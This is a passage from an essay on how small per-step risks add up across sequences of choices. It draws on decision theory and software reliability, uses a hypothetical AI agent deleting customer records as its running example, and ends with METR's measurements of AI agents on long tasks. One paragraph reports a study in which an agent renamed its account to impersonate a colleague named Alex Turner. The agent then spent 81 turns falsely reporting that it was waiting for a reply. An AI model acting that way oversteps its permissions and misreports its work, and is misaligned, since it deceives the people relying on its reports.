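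The second step is where judging acts and judging sequences come apart. Dougherty defends it with the principle that when a risky act affects only one person, its permissibility depends only on its effects on that person. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Permissibility and the Aggregation of Risks*, replies that the step is ambiguous. Writing ◆ for "it is permissible that" and A₁, A₂ and so on for the acts, its conclusion could mean either of two things:

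- ◆A₁ and ◆A₂ and … and ◆Aₙ (each act is permissible)
- ◆(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) (doing all of them is permissible)

The argument requires the whole sequence to be permissible, but the permissibility of each act doesn't establish that. For example, someone who has promised to leave a slice of cake may eat either of the last two slices, but not both. Kirkpatrick makes a similar point about risk, using the example of a gun that has a one in four chance of causing serious harm each time someone fires it. Firing it once at each of two people raises the chance of seriously harming at least one of them to about 44 percent.

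The same ambiguity affects the claim that if an agent may ignore each of 500 chances, it may ignore all of them together. Kirkpatrick seems right about the logic, but his reply gives little guidance to someone in the middle of a sequence. At some point the person handing out the chancy antidote would have to switch to the reliable one. The next victim would have the same headache and face the same one-in-a-billion risk as the others, and could fairly ask why they have to keep the headache.

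Dougherty also considers allowing people to take a risk whenever doing so is in everyone's interest in advance. Each poisoned person can expect to gain from the risky antidote, whereas abandoning Jones is certain to be bad for Jones. He worries that if an act ends up killing someone, it is unclear why it should matter that the act once looked good for them. The proposal also does little to justify the deletions, since the company benefits from a tidy database while the customers bear the risk.

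### The self-torturer

In a case the philosopher Warren Quinn published in 1990, a sequence of apparently sensible steps leads to disaster without any element of chance. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and the difference between neighboring settings is too small for him to feel. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move back down. Every week it seems that he should take the money, because the next setting will feel the same. Eventually he is in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

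Quinn answers that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though one more step will still look like an improvement when he gets there. To follow this advice, he must treat the steps as parts of one plan and turn down $10,000 offered for a change he can't feel.

The deletions are easier than the self-torturer's case in one respect, because the agent can work out from the first record whether a deletion is worth its risk. It therefore doesn't need a stopping point to avoid a bad deal. The self-torturer cannot feel the difference each step makes, but an agent that ignores the chance of error does so by choice.

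### Caution in a single choice and in the long run

Repetition can also make a risk more attractive. Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* discusses a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a series of one hundred such bets. The series has an expected gain of $5,000 and less than a 0.5 percent chance of losing money overall.

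The deletions show the same effect if each wrong one costs $100. The agent still has a 39.4 percent chance of making at least one error, but it loses money on the night only if it makes three or more, which has a chance of about 1.4 percent. The chance of at least one error is therefore a poor guide to whether the batch is worth running when the losses are separate and modest. That chance matters much more under the $50,000 fine, because the first error incurs the whole loss.

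Samuelson showed that his colleague's choices don't fit expected utility theory if the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the series. Thoma examines a rival theory that allows them, the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory*. It values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might use the square of that chance as the weight. One bet is then worth −$100 + 0.5² × $300, or −$25, so the agent refuses it. Two bets together are worth −$12.50, but three are worth about $9, and a hundred just over $4,000.

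Suppose the colleague gets one bet a day for a hundred days. If he makes *resolute* choices, he picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, so he accepts every bet. If he makes *sophisticated* choices, he predicts what he will want later and works backwards. He sees that he will refuse the last bet when it is the only one left. That makes the second-to-last effectively a single bet, so he will refuse it too, and so on back to the first. He therefore refuses all of them, although on the first day he would have paid up to about $4,000 to bind himself to accepting them. This reasoning only works if there is a known last day. If he always thinks that many more bets are likely to follow, sophisticated choice can also lead him to accept.

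Thoma's main point is that most risky choices belong to a longer series, since people choose how to travel and where to eat throughout their lives. If an agent is resolute and considers all of these choices together, its caution about small bets largely disappears and it behaves roughly like someone who maximises expected utility. But if it may group its choices however it likes, the same degree of caution can justify almost any choice. In one of her examples, a commuter prefers a bicycle to an unreliable train when she plans two days at a time, but prefers the train when she plans three.

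An agent's special attitude to small risks in a single act can disappear once the agent considers enough acts together. This is awkward for anyone who wants such an attitude, whether they want to give a small chance of a bad result extra weight, as Buchak's theory was supposed to do, or to ignore it.

### A money pump for agents that ignore small chances

An agent that discounts small probabilities can come to reject its own plan, because mixing gambles can make a large loss improbable enough to ignore. Kosonen uses this reversal to build a *money pump*, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free. Many decision theorists see vulnerability to such trades as a sign of irrational preferences.

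Suppose the agent's threshold is 1 percent. It holds a ticket with a 98 percent chance of simply paying $1. Otherwise, the ticket turns into a gamble with a 49 percent chance of losing $1,000,000 and a 51 percent chance of winning $1. The overall chance of losing the million is 0.98 percent, so the agent ignores it and values the ticket at $1. The sums are only for illustration, but the structure is Kosonen's:

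1. Before the agent knows what the ticket will do, a trader offers to replace it with one that is the same except that it always leaves the agent a cent worse off.
2. If the agent refuses and the ticket turns into the gamble, the trader offers to cancel the gamble for free, which leaves the agent with nothing.

The agent foresees that it would accept the second offer, since a 49 percent chance of losing a million is far above its threshold. Refusing the first offer therefore gives it a 98 percent chance of $1 and otherwise nothing, which is worth 98 cents. The replacement ticket is worth 99 cents, so the agent accepts it. But it could have kept the original ticket without paying anything by refusing both offers.

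A *myopic* agent avoids this by choosing whatever looks best at the moment. It keeps its ticket at the first stage and cancels the gamble at the second. Kosonen objects that ignoring one's own future choices is unreasonable, and that a trader can exploit a myopic agent by reversing the order. If the agent starts with the 98 percent chance of $1, it will pay a cent for the ticket with the gamble. If the gamble comes up, the agent will then cancel it and end up with what it had at the start, minus a cent.

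Myopic choice also leads to what Kosonen calls Discounter's Ruin. The threshold is now just below 1 percent, and the agent first risks a cent for a 1 percent chance of $10. If it wins, it risks the $10 for a 1 percent chance of $10,000, and if it wins again, it risks that for a 1 percent chance of $10 million. It counts the prize at every stage, because 1 percent is just above the threshold. But the whole plan has a one in a million chance of winning the $10 million, and the agent would have ignored that chance if it had been offered as a single gamble.

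A resolute agent refuses the first trade and commits itself to keeping the gamble if it comes up. It loses no money to the trader, but it may then have to accept a 49 percent chance of losing $1,000,000 for the sake of winning a dollar, when it could have walked away with nothing. Kosonen says no reasonable theory recommends this. Resoluteness works well for Samuelson's colleague because his plan is good, but here it makes the agent carry out a terrible one.

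A *self-regulating* agent avoids any option if choices it would willingly make later could lead from there to a plan it wouldn't choose directly. Kosonen adapts this policy from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Of the three available plans, the agent would choose to keep the original ticket and the gamble. But refusing the first offer leads to cancelling the gamble later, and accepting it leads to the more expensive ticket. Neither response leads to the plan the agent prefers, so the policy doesn't help it choose. Kosonen also tries narrower policies that forbid only plans in which the agent overpays, and finds that small changes to the offers make these fail too.

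Losing a cent to a trader is hardly serious, and Kosonen notes that agents who maximise expected utility are also open to some money pumps if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. It is more worrying that the agent would lock in the gamble at the start if it could. Suppose the deletion agent has to write its instructions in advance, including what to do if the archive is damaged that night, which has a 2 percent chance. Carrying on with a damaged archive would have a 49 percent chance of destroying the whole database. At the start of the night, the chance of both happening is 0.98 percent, small enough for the agent to ignore, so it would tell itself to carry on if this saved even a minute, although an agent facing the damaged archive would obviously stop.

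### Prohibited harms

Adding up expected losses doesn't help people who think some acts are wrong whatever the benefits. Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises the problem with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him is justified if he is trying to kill them, but on an absolutist view it is wrong if he has no idea of the danger, however many people it would save. The person with the rifle doesn't know for sure which is true.

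Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three views an absolutist could take about when a prohibition applies. It could apply whenever there is any chance that an act is of the forbidden kind, but nearly every act has some such chance, so almost nothing would be allowed. It could apply only when the act is certain to be of that kind, but then it would almost never apply. Or it could apply only when the chance is above a threshold.

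Using infinite numbers doesn't avoid the choice. In an example from Martin Smith, who also wrote about the roof supports, a doctor can treat a fatal disease with any of three medicines, which have a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If a death is infinitely bad, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, although the third is obviously best. Smith can rank them correctly by comparing the risk of death first and considering lesser harms only to break ties. But under this ranking, no lesser benefit can justify any risk of death, however small, so he too needs a threshold.

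Suppose there are two skiers on separate slopes, each about to kill a different group of ten people. Someone may shoot a skier only if the chance that he is innocent is at most 5 percent. On the evidence, each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, and the two chances are independent. Judged separately, each shooting is permissible. But the chance that both skiers are guilty is 0.96², or about 92 percent, so shooting both carries nearly an 8 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person. If the threshold applies to the pair, it is wrong to shoot both.

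This violates a principle that Huemer calls *Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong*. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it should be appropriate to do both. He extends the problem to any view on which one kind of reason outweighs any amount of some lesser good. For example, the careful judge with 100 convictions has probably punished someone innocent, and a whole legal system almost certainly will. If it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, then it seems wrong to have such a system at all.

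The problem also arises for reasons in favor of acting. Suppose one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief, but only counts in a decision if the chance of producing it is at least 10 percent. Two struggling artists each need $10,000, and each has an 8 percent chance of producing a masterpiece with it. Judged separately, each grant looks like a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But funding both artists gives about a 15 percent chance of a masterpiece, so a donor with $20,000 should apparently support both.

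Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Michael Smith that the prohibition protects people as individuals. The person with the rifle has to justify each shot to the skier it would kill, and the evidence about one skier doesn't affect what the other can complain about. On this view, both shots are permissible, and firing both needs no further justification. The drawback is that the same reasoning permits shooting 100 such skiers, even when there is a 98 percent chance that at least one is innocent.

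Their reply helps with repetition, because an agent that has to justify its acts to each person separately has to add up all the risks it imposes on that person. If one deletion that puts a customer's record at a 1 in 1,000 risk is acceptable, then 500 deletions that each put a different customer's record at that risk would be too. But 500 such acts would not be acceptable if they all put the same customer's record at risk, because that customer faces a 39.4 percent chance of losing it. This distinction seems right for deciding whether someone has a complaint. It is less useful for shared losses, such as a fine that the company pays whichever record is wrong.

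According to Smith, Lee-Stronach leaves any outcome whose probability is below the threshold out of the description of the decision, and lets the threshold vary with the stakes and with how much time the agent has. The description for each skier separately would leave out the possibility that he is innocent, while the description for the pair would include the possibility of killing at least one innocent person. The result depends on whether the person with the rifle faces one decision or two. A stricter threshold for each shot when there are two skiers would remove the conflict, but then a second skier on another slope could make it wrong to save the first group of ten. Smith also prefers to keep improbable outcomes in the description and leave them out only when calculating, so that an agent can restore them when its evidence changes. This matters in a long sequence because the agent may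 learn about earlier errors along the way.

Lazar's *In Dubious Battle* rejects thresholds for the ethics of killing and argues for a decision-theoretic approach. This can avoid the conflict between judgments of each shot and of the pair. Suppose killing an innocent skier counts as heavily as 20 other deaths, and each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. Each shot saves ten people and has an expected loss of 0.04 × 20, or 0.8, so it is worth 9.2 lives, and both together are worth 18.4. If each skier is 60 percent likely to be innocent instead, each shot is worth −2 and both are worth −4. Judgments of the act and the sequence always agree as long as the values add up. However, the prohibition is no longer absolute, since saving enough lives could justify killing someone known to be innocent.

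### Where a sequence begins and ends

Judging a whole sequence requires deciding which actions belong to it. The deletion agent's task might take a night, but the agent may have another task the next night, and other copies of it may be running elsewhere. In the table, the chance of error stays at 1 in 1,000 per deletion, and only the definition of the sequence changes.

| What counts as the sequence | Deletions | Total risk | Expected errors |
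|---|---|---|---|
| One act | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| One night | 500 | 39.4% | 0.5 |
| A week of nights | 3,500 | 97% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 copies for one night | 500,000 | almost 100% | 500 |
| A clerk's career of 10,000 nights | 5,000,000 | almost 100% | 5,000 |

A task is the most natural unit for judging risk, but whoever assigns the work decides how large a task is, so processing the same 500 records can be one task or fifty. A day has a clearer boundary, but that boundary has no bearing on the risk.

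A lifetime is a less arbitrary period over which to judge risk. Thoma cites the decision theorist James Joyce's view that a decision about a small part of one's affairs is rational only if one is justified in believing that one would decide the same way after considering everything. For choices over time, that means considering a whole life. But if the threshold applies to a whole life, almost no risk is small enough to ignore. To keep the total risk over the clerk's career below 1 percent, the chance of error in each deletion could be no more than about 1 in 500 million. The total risk is also uninformative on this scale. Cutting the clerk's error rate to a tenth would lower the expected number of errors from 5,000 to 500, but the chance of making at least one would still be almost 100 percent.

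Anyone who takes a lifetime view must also decide whether past risks count. If they do, an old clerk who has worked carefully for years has less freedom to take a small risk than a new clerk, although the risk to the next customer is the same. If only future risks count, the freedom to take small risks grows as the end approaches. An agent with a 1 percent threshold and 500 records to consider would have to take the chance of error seriously for most of the night. With only ten records left, the remaining risk would be just under 1 percent, so the agent could ignore the chance of error for those ten, even though its evidence about them would be no better than its evidence about the first ten.

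Copies of one program make the question even harder, because no copy controls what the others do. If 1,000 copies each delete ten records, each copy stays just below a 1 percent threshold, but at least one of them will almost certainly destroy a real customer's record. Parfit sometimes magnifies a small effect by imagining that everyone acts alike, and identical copies that follow the same rule in similar circumstances really do act alike. The person who writes the rule makes one decision for all of them, and can calculate the risk across all the copies even if no single copy knows how many there are. So it may be acceptable for a copy to follow a rule that ignores the chance of error only if the person who wrote the rule took that chance into account.

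An agent could also choose where a sequence begins and ends. Thoma's objection to this applies to thresholds at least as strongly as to Buchak's theory. The agent can ignore every error if it may treat each record as a separate sequence, but almost none if it has to treat its whole life as one sequence, so the threshold hardly guides it.

An agent that weighs small chances instead of ignoring them has much less need for a boundary. Thoma points out that when gambles are independent in both probability and utility, an expected utility maximiser gets the same answer whether it considers them one at a time or all together. It has to group acts only when one affects the probability or utility of another's outcomes, and the group consists of the acts linked in this way. If the regulator charges at most one $50,000 fine per quarter, the agent should consider all the quarter's deletions together,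 including those made by other copies of the program, but it can consider each deletion by itself if the regulator fines each wrong one separately.

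## When many steps rest on the same assumption

Even if no deletion affects another, all 500 may depend on the same unverified fact, in which case their errors are not independent. Suppose a programmer gave the agent a matching rule that ignores dates of birth. The rule will confuse every mother and daughter on the list who share a name and an address. If the agent finds out that record 12 belonged to a real customer, it should think it more likely that record 212 did too.

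Without independence, the per-step chances no longer fix the total risk at 39.4 percent, and give only a range:

largest per-step chance ≤ total risk ≤ sum of the per-step chances

The total risk is at least the chance of an error at the riskiest step, because that error alone would be an error in the sequence. It is at most the sum of the chances at each step, because the sum counts every run with an error at least once. For 500 deletions with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error each, the total risk is therefore between 0.1 and 50 percent. It reaches 50 percent if the list is equally likely to contain one real customer or none, and the agent has no idea which record would be the customer's.

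### The same average chance of error

Suppose a colleague sends the agent a list of records to delete and says they are all duplicates. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the colleague attached the wrong file, a list of 500 real customers. Each deletion then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and so does the whole batch, because the deletions are either all right or all wrong.

In a mixed case, the matching rule has a 10 percent chance of being bad. A bad rule errs independently on 1 record in 100, and a good one never errs. The chance of error for any one record is 0.1 × 0.01, which is again 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one error in 500 records is 0.1 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), or about 9.9 percent.

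| Source of error | Total risk | Expected errors | Average number of errors, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 39.4% | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Possibly bad matching rule | 9.9% | 0.5 | 5 |
| Possibly wrong file | 0.1% | 0.5 | 500 |

A rule based only on the chance of any error ranks the wrong file as by far the safest case, and an agent using it with a threshold of 1 in 100 ignores the danger completely. But if each wrong deletion costs $1,000, the batch is worth about minus $250 in all three cases. Even tail discounting fails here, although it handled independent errors well when the agent applied it to the whole batch. The loss of all 500 customers falls within the worst 1 percent of outcomes, so the agent discards it and values the batch at plus $250.

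Under the single $50,000 fine, though, the doubtful file is the safest case, with an expected fine of only $50. The expected fine is about $5,000 for the doubtful matching rule and about $19,700 for independent errors. However, if the company could survive losing a handful of customers but not a hundred, only the doubtful file could realistically ruin it.

Basing the permission on knowledge doesn't help with the wrong file. An agent that knows it has the right file relies on one premise, not 500, so giving up multi-premise closure doesn't stop it from ignoring the risk. Smith's normality rule does better if the mix-up is only slightly abnormal. With a threshold of 1, the agent must consider losing all 500 customers if the mix-up is abnormal to degree 1, but it may still ignore a mix-up of degree 2.

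Repeating an action doesn't make an error more likely when every repetition depends entirely on the same assumption. Rethink Priorities quotes Kosonen's example of an astronomical number of agents who all face Pascal's Mugging. Even if they all pay, the chance that any of them gets the promised happiness stays small, because either the mugger has magical powers or he doesn't. Likewise, the 500th deletion doesn't raise the chance that the agent has the wrong file, but it adds a dollar to the expected loss, just as the first did.

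### A total risk that stops growing

The mixed case has the same structure as a theory of how regulators certify aircraft software, from Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They argue that reviewing requirements and code mainly raises confidence that the software has no serious faults at all. If the software is fault-free with probability *f*, and faulty software fails on each use with probability *q*, then

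P(no failure in *n* uses) = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The first term doesn't depend on *n*, so the chance of never failing can't fall below *f*. For the matching rule, *f* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.01, so the total risk can't rise above 10 percent. It passes the 1 in 100 threshold at the 11th deletion, as it does with independent errors. Over a clerk's career of 5 million deletions, the risk reaches 10 percent, compared with almost 100 percent if errors were independent. But if the rule is bad, the clerk would make about 50,000 errors over that career. The 10 percent limit also applies to 1,000 copies of a program that all use the same rule.

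The limit also holds only if there is some chance that the rule is perfect. If even a good rule errs once in 100,000 records, the total risk still rises toward 100 percent, but more slowly.

### How errors cluster

Software engineers have long known that failures tend to cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews several causes. A program may receive a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault, a failure may corrupt the program's internal state and so cause more failures, or working conditions may get steadily harder. The paper's model uses the overall chance that a run of the program fails and the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. If the deletions have a 1 in 1,000 chance of error overall and a 1 in 2 chance right after another error, errors come in groups of two on average and the total risk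 is about 22 percent.

AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) labelled each step of agents' work on software and computer tasks as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, 3.0 percent of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4 percent of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. Some of the difference may come from hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one leads to another. The researchers judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, so a reasonable step based on a false premise wouldn't count as an error.

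*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that took many steps based on one false belief. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Instead of finding him in the company chat, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Counting those turns as 81 separate errors would overstate how often the agent was careless, because its main failure was not checking one belief.

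Errors can also concentrate in a few steps without being correlated. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that language models make errors mainly at a few key tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so their reliability depends on how many of these there are, not on the total length. This is a reply to the familiar argument that models must fail at long outputs, because a 1 percent chance of error per token gives a 100-token answer only a 37 percent chance of being entirely correct. Concentration alone doesn't lower the total risk. If 20 of the 500 records each have a 1 in 40 chance of error and the rest have none, the average is still 1 in 1,000 and the total risk is 39.7 percent, slightly more than if the risk were spread evenly. But an agent that can recognise the 20 difficult records only has to check those.

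Language models also tend to repeat mistakes. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a survey that sorted the errors of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories and found that a few categories accounted for most of them. This gives some reason to expect copies of a model to fail on the same records, though it doesn't prove that errors on one task are correlated.

### Learning from verified success

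If errors have a shared cause, the agent can learn about later deletions by checking earlier ones. Suppose it checks the first 100 deletions in the mixed case and finds them all correct. A good rule would certainly produce this result, while a bad one would produce it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance that the rule is bad falls from 10 percent to 0.1 × 0.37 ÷ (0.1 × 0.37 + 0.9), or about 3.9 percent. The chance of error on the next record is a hundredth of that, or about 0.04 percent.

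| Deletions verified as correct | Chance that the rule is bad | Chance of error on the next record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 3.9% | 1 in 2,560 |
| 239 | just under 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 500 | 0.07% | 1 in 137,000 |

After 239 verified successes, the total risk from all further deletions is below 1 percent, however many there are, if the later records are like the earlier ones. An agent that ignores risks below 1 in 100 could then ignore this one indefinitely, even if it applied that threshold to all future deletions together. A single verified error would show that the rule is bad and raise the chance of error on the next record to 1 in 100.

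How much the agent learns from checking records depends on how the errors arise. If they are independent and the agent is sure of the 1 in 1,000 rate, 100 successes give it no reason to change its estimate for record 101. If the only danger is a wrong file, the agent can check one record to find out whether the other 499 are right.

The agent learns nothing from errors that nobody can detect. If customers never find out that their records are gone, they won't complain whether the rule is good or bad, so the chance of a bad rule stays at 10 percent. If one error in ten leads to a complaint, 100 deletions without complaints lower the next chance of error only to about 1 in 1,095. AI agents face this problem in practice. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1 percent of failed runs in software engineering and computer use ended on a step that looked correct. Agents may also fail to use contrary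 evidence. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Those figures come from annotations by an AI model, so they are less reliable than a human count would be.

Even finding every failure may not be enough if the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can brake when it shouldn't or fail to brake when it should. They show that a log that counts failures without distinguishing these types can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. It is also hard to verify the right answer when the monitor's action changes what happens next, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't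 show that braking was necessary. Deletion causes a similar problem, since it may destroy the record that would have shown the mistake.

The figures in the table also depend on the agent's initial assumptions. If the agent had instead started with a 50 percent chance that the rule errs once in 500 records, the average error rate would still be 1 in 1,000, but 100 verified successes would lower it only to about 1 in 1,110. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes *conservative Bayesian inference*, which tries to limit this dependence by updating every set of initial probabilities that fits the available evidence and using the most pessimistic result. If an agent is 90 percent confident that the rule is perfect, but has no idea how often a bad rule would err, then after 100 verified successes the worst assumption for the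 remaining 400 deletions is that a bad rule errs about once in 240 records. A rule that erred much more often would probably have failed already, and one that erred much less often would be less likely to fail in the remaining deletions. Under this assumption, the chance of at least one error in those deletions is about 5.5 percent, compared with 3.8 percent if a bad rule errs once in 100 records.

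Rushby and colleagues suggest that aviation gains confidence in a similar way. An aircraft type may make about a thousand test flights before certification and a hundred million or more in service. The tests alone can't justify confidence in its whole lifetime, but they only have to justify confidence in the first few months, when the fleet is small. If those months pass without failure, they help to justify confidence in the next few months with a larger fleet.

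But Salako and Zhao found that favorable tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system if that confidence starts too low, and that a perfect record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some failures. A plausible explanation is that a long run of successes could come either from a reliable system or from one whose successes and failures both come in long streaks. A few isolated failures would be evidence against the second possibility. An agent that handled its first 100 files without error has a similar reason not to trust that result if the files all came from one well-kept branch office.

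### When the estimate itself is wrong

Someone has to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance of error, and all 500 deletions inherit any mistake in that estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the event and *A* is the claim that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

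P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not-*A*) P(not-*A*)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The researchers apply this to a safety analysis for a particle accelerator, which put the chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Even if each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, far more than the risk it was meant to rule out. The accelerator ran for five years before other researchers noticed a gap in the analysis. It had used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have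 been around to observe the Earth's destruction. A corrected estimate of the risk was still extremely low.

For the deletions, suppose an audit puts the per-step chance of error at one in a million, which gives a total risk of 0.05 percent. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the audit examined the wrong kind of record, and that in that case 10 percent of deletions are wrong. The per-step chance is then about 1 in 1,000 and the total risk is about 1.05 percent, just above the agent's threshold. Almost all of that risk comes from the possible flaw in the audit, so making the matching rule more accurate would hardly help.

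Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is extremely low, a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because nearly any other value is higher. They accept that this doesn't hold for ordinary probabilities. Their reasoning is convincing for an estimate of one in a billion and somewhat less so for 1 in 1,000. A more serious difficulty is that P(*X* | not-*A*) is often little better than a guess, as they admit for particle accelerators, and the answer can depend almost entirely on it. A second, independent argument makes the guess matter less. If two audits each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and those chances are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. It is higher if both audits use the same customer list, because an error in the list could affect both.

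### Rounding down when the evidence is coarse

Rethink Priorities draws almost the opposite lesson from uncertain estimates. If the evidence can't distinguish a tiny probability from zero, an agent may sometimes round it down to zero. Evidence about rare events is often coarse, like a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can't reliably distinguish a board 10.4 cm wide from one 10.6 cm wide. This *epistemic rounding down* has an advantage over a fixed probability threshold because the precision of the evidence helps determine what the agent may ignore.

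Evidence that is precise enough for one decision can be much too imprecise for 500. Suppose an audit of 300 deletions finds no errors. The matching rule may be perfect, but a rule that errs once in 100 records would also pass such an audit about 5 percent of the time. Treating an error rate between 0 and 1 percent as zero may be harmless for a single deletion. Over 500 independent deletions, the risk is still zero if the rule is perfect, but at a 1 percent error rate the chance of at least one error is 99.3 percent, and the agent would destroy five customers' records on average.

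Rethink Priorities considers a similar objection, in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and each of a billion people could fire a missile with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of diverting it. If they all fire, the chance that at least one missile succeeds is about 63 percent, but if they all round their chance down to zero, nobody fires. Even when the evidence leaves each missile's exact chance uncertain, rounding down "seems reckless". The reply is that an agent may choose which probability in the uncertain range to act on, and should choose a higher one when underestimating would be much worse than overestimating.

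This gives the right answer about the asteroid, but it means that coarse evidence alone doesn't justify rounding down. Rounding down is easier to defend when many remote possibilities on both sides offset one another, such as a missile diverting the asteroid or terrorists stealing the missile to steer the asteroid toward Earth. Wrong deletions don't offset one another. If checking the matching rule costs a few dollars and a bad rule could destroy five customers' records, the agent should act on a probability near the top of the range, even if it could reasonably have used zero for a single record.

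## How failures accumulate in AI agents on long tasks

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong deletion is an assumption, but researchers have measured how often real AI agents fail and how quickly their success rate drops as tasks get longer. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) expresses an agent's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it usually takes much less time than the person.

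### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an AI agent's 50 percent horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks. The length of each task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

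The curve is logistic, so the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task doubles in length:

ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = *β* · log₂(*T*₅₀ ÷ *t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *T*₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* is the steepness of the curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average *β* of roughly 0.6 for the original tasks, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 35 percent of four-hour tasks.

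On the original suite of 170 tasks, the 50 percent horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. On this new suite, the horizon has doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 minutes on the new one, though the new figure could plausibly be anywhere from 170 to 729 minutes. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

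The best models have since reached the limits of that suite. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

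The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler's (2026) reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however he treated the human times. But the horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when he accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages.

### A constant chance of failure

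A single number for each agent doesn't explain why longer tasks are harder. If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a sixteen-hour task by doing one eight-hour task after another? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, answers that it has to avoid failing for twice as long. He proposes that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, where the hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of work, given no failure so far. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

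*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* ÷ *T*₅₀)

This is the formula for independent errors, with minutes of human work in place of deletions. The 50 percent horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

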